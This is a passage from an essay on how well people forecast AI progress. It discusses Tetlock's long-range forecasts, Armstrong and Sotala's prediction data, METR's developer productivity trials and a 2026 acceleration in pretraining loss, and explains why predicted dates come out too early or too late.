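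So experts can sometimes predict 25 years ahead, at least on some subjects. But the groups were small and had little time to think, and the scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, which left 65% of all answers at zero. The study also provides very little evidence about fast-moving technology, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that rarely change. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change, so "no change" is a good first guess for a border. That guess would be terrible for a benchmark score such as Vibe Code Bench, where GPT-5 scored 20% and the leading model scored 94% about 15 months later.

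### Always the same distance away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the best-known collection of old AI predictions. The collection holds 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with human-level abilities, a broader goal than level 5. The most popular dates were 16 to 25 years ahead, accounting for 21 of the 62 predictions the paper labelled as expert and 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed were spread out in much the same way, so for decades people seem to have kept choosing dates a similar number of years ahead.

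Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That result came from a spreadsheet error, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered and both men accepted. The column they had read as "is this person an expert?" actually recorded how the person had reached the prediction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by profession, using a range of 10 to 25 years:

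| Group | Share predicting 10 to 25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

After the correction, most groups still favor predictions of 10 to 25 years, though the data are sparse. The preference is weaker among ordinary AI researchers and absent among people outside the field. The sample is also biased because it consists mostly of people who chose to publish a date, while a survey of many researchers counts as one entry.

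A forecaster who always puts a milestone the same number of years away will miss in both directions. AI reached level 1, writing a single function, in 2021. In 1991, someone who always put that ten years away would have predicted 2001, 20 years too early. In 2011 they would have predicted 2021, which was right. In 2020 they would have predicted 2030, nine years too late.

Surveys of AI researchers show some of this habit of predicting the same number of years ahead each time. By Scott Alexander's calculation, the median predicted dates slipped by three years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. That is about half the six years they would have slipped if the researchers had named the same number of years ahead both times, whereas fixed dates would not have moved at all. Because AI learned several of the tasks early, the predicted dates should, if anything, have moved closer.

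That slip may reflect the habit, but it could have other causes, because different people answered the two surveys. The median for simple Python code also moved earlier, from 2026 to 2025. And a constant distance isn't always a mistake, as the example of forecaster A showed. A better test would ask the same people the same question every few years. The constant-distance explanation still has more evidence than most of the others, because something like it appears in both published predictions and surveys.

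Armstrong and Sotala suggest one reason why the habit persists. People become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in 20 years has to wait 20 years to find out. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which they later wrote with a third author, examines five cases and concludes that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. Five cases are too few to establish either point.

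### Why dates come out too early

A demonstration shows that AI has done something once. A forecaster who takes it as proof that AI can do the same thing reliably will predict too early a date, since a long project needs nearly every step to work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 measurement of this gap, in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 80% of problems produces an acceptable change on only about 40%. The measurement isolates the gap because the tests and the maintainers judged the same code, but it doesn't show whether any forecaster chose an early date because they overlooked the gap.

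People can also misjudge how much AI is currently helping them, which gives their forecasts a bad starting point. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own work, most an hour or two long, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), as quoted in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The developers believed that AI had sped them up.

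The trial assigned AI to tasks at random, so the slowdown isn't just due to developers using AI on harder jobs. The trial is therefore strong evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work. It is weaker evidence about forecasts, since METR did not test whether the developers who felt most helped also expected automation soonest. It also involved early-2025 tools and developers who knew their projects very well. METR (2025) worried that readers would take the result as proof that AI tools were useless in general.

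The results changed when METR repeated the experiment with the tools of late 2025. METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

METR thought the true gain could be much larger. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) explains that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the experiment or kept certain tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks and AI would halve the time for five of them, saving a quarter of the total. If she holds back those five because she doesn't want to risk doing them by hand, the experiment will find no gain. METR is changing the design for this reason. In a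 July note, METR's Thomas Kwa argued from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic that coding agents had probably more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers there. His estimate depends on standard economic assumptions and doesn't come from a randomized experiment.

Deployment is easy to leave out of a forecast because the difficult-looking part comes first. When Karpathy felt that MenuGen was 80% done, he would have expected the rest to take a quarter of the effort he had already spent. If it was really 20% done, the rest would take four times the effort already spent, so his estimate of the remaining work was off by a factor of 16. In the App Store trial, Apple's approval took about 320 times as long as the agent's 45 minutes of work. These individual cases make it plausible that forecasters forget about accounts, reviews and rules, but no experiment has shown that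 this changes the dates they predict. Armstrong and Sotala do cite older research in which people were quite good at estimating how long projects would take if they weren't involved in them, a condition that an executive predicting his own company's product doesn't meet.

Several conditions may also have to hold at once. Suppose an AI-run business needs reliable code, secure payments, a legal owner and customers who trust it, and the median estimate for each is 12 years away. If the four are independent and each has a constant monthly chance of arriving, the median date for having all of them is almost 32 years away. If any one of them were enough, it would be three years away. A forecaster who predicts 12 years for the business could therefore be far too early or far too late, depending on which case applies.

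The arithmetic is certain, but it is unclear how much it affects actual predictions. Few people who predict a date list the conditions behind it, so usually nobody can check whether they combined them wrongly. The conditions are also linked. A model that writes more reliable code will probably also handle payments better, so all the conditions would be met sooner than if they were independent.

The most popular explanation for early dates is that predictors gain money and reputation from them, but the evidence for this is thin. Armstrong and Sotala describe the usual argument, which is that a date 15 to 25 years away is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant but too far off to be proved wrong during the predictor's current career. Their data fit this explanation, but would fit equally well if people find 20 years a comfortable number. They also tested the theory that people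 predict AI just in time to save their own lives, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Tetlock and colleagues tested a related idea, that specialists exaggerate the risks that make their subject important. Nuclear specialists overestimated proliferation less than the other forecasters did. But Tetlock had promised the specialists anonymity, which removed much of the reward for a dramatic answer, so we can infer little from this result about predictions that chief executives make in public.

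A forecaster's motive is hard to identify from the outside, as with Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code. He runs a company that sells AI for writing code, so an early date could help his business. But AI was already writing far more of the code at his company than elsewhere, and an honest person who generalised from that would have made the same mistake. Separating the two explanations would require comparing what executives predict in public with what they predict in private with a prize for accuracy.

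### Why dates come out too late

A prediction is most clearly too late when it gives a future date for something AI has already done. The 2022 survey of researchers contained several such predictions, including the forecasts for Python code and poker. The most likely explanation is that respondents didn't know AI could already do these tasks, but some may have pictured a harder task, and we can't distinguish the two from the survey. Giving half of a panel a one-page summary of current abilities would show how much of the error comes from ignorance.

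Another possible cause is treating exponential growth as a straight line. Suppose the length of job an AI agent can finish grows from one hour to two hours in seven months. A straight-line forecast adds an hour every seven months, so it predicts seven hours three and a half years from the start. If the length doubles every seven months instead, it will be 64 hours by then, which the straight-line forecast would take almost 37 years to reach.

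Straight-line thinking may explain why so many people outside the field expected slow progress, but that is a guess. The nearest evidence in Tetlock and colleagues' paper concerns cumulative risk, which is calculated differently from compound growth. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast small yearly risks add up. For example, something with an independent 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening within a century. Straight-line thinking also can't explain why people who deliberately extrapolated exponentials missed. Many of AI Digest's forecasters did this for revenue, as Cotra did for time horizons, and they were still too cautious because growth itself got faster.

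New methods can make growth faster, and forecasters can't extrapolate from a method that nobody has invented. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between progress that comes from hard work and money, which people predict fairly well, and progress that needs a new idea. Their 2012 example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem from 1859. They pointed out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such a problem will be solved.

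For software, the important new method was probably training models by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI's abilities began rising faster around when these reasoning models appeared in 2024. Several things changed in the same few months, including how much computing a model could use for each answer, so the timing alone doesn't identify the cause.

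The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that the new training was not aimed at such conditions. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2026) reports that OpenAI's progress on a broad index of abilities roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If each company sped up when it adopted large-scale training of this kind, the method is a good explanation for the speedup. This comparison is the closest thing to a natural experiment on any cause of predicted dates being too late, but it covers only two companies and a few noisy data points.

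A forecaster can allow for new methods without knowing what they will be. If there is an 8% chance each year of a new method that greatly speeds up progress, the chance of at least one within ten years is 57%. A ten-year forecast that leaves out such methods because none looks likely this year will be too slow more often than not.

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made one of the largest errors in the late direction. The experts expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI did so in July 2025. The superforecasters generally knew less about AI than the experts, which may explain why their forecast was later. But the experts were also five years too late, perhaps because they couldn't foresee reasoning models, or because they assumed that progress would stay as slow as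 it had been. Any of these causes would make a forecast too late, so we can't tell from the result which were responsible.

### A trend that sped up

A forecaster can measure a trend correctly and still make a wrong prediction because the trend later changes. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and later learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

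In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on code from OpenAI's own software. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Extending the old line from February to November 2026 would have given a fall of less than 0.02. The new line gives about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

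gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break came because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the speed comes from catching up and may not last. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since the test set is small.

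The more important problem for forecasting is that loss and useful abilities can change independently. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Almost all the progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. A forecaster who relied on loss would have expected AI to learn programming much later than it did. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this happens because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

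In 2026, predictions could instead be too early. Loss fell much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither METR's nor Epoch AI's broad index of abilities shows a matching break. Someone who assumed that abilities had also sped up sevenfold would predict dates that are far too early. METR's researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use long answers. An index could then rise without a better loss, so the two needn't speed up together. The break is good evidence that a steady trend can change suddenly, but why it changed and how much that matters for software are still matters of interpretation.

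### Too early and too late at once

A single forecaster can make both errors about the same piece of software. Suppose that in January 2023 she expected AI to build a complete application (level 3) in January 2029 and to run almost any ordinary application reliably (level 5) a year later. AI was building small web applications by February 2026, so her date for level 3 was nearly three years too late. If level 5 arrives six years after that, in February 2032, her date for level 5 will be two years too early. She would have underestimated both how fast AI would learn to build software and how much longer it would take to run it reliably.

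The two errors can also cancel. If the gap between the levels turns out to be four years instead of six, level 5 will arrive in February 2030, a month after the date she predicted. She would look like an excellent forecaster, although she had been wrong by about three years on each part. Asking forecasters for a date for each level would reveal both errors.

AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, which may explain why abilities ran ahead of forecasts while deployment lagged behind them. Reinforcement learning works well for code and mathematics because a program can mark thousands of attempts automatically. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A test can show within seconds whether the booking site rejects two lessons at the same hour, but finding out whether the site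 is still secure and useful after a year takes a year, which is too slow to repeat thousands of times during training. This explanation is plausible and fits METR's recent results on tasks requiring judgement, but nobody has tested it on deployed applications.

The pattern has exceptions. AI Digest's forecasters were too optimistic about repairing code, which a computer can check, and too cautious about computer use. But computer use may also have become easy to check, since a test can inspect the finished document.

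Two sound measurements from METR's 2025 work can lead to opposite mistakes. METR found that AI could complete software tasks that take a person one to two hours, and that this length was growing rapidly. It also found that year that AI slowed experienced developers down. Someone who generalised from the first result would have expected large gains in everyday programming before developers had them. Generalising from the slowdown would have meant missing how close useful agents were. By December, Karpathy was leaving most of his programming to them.
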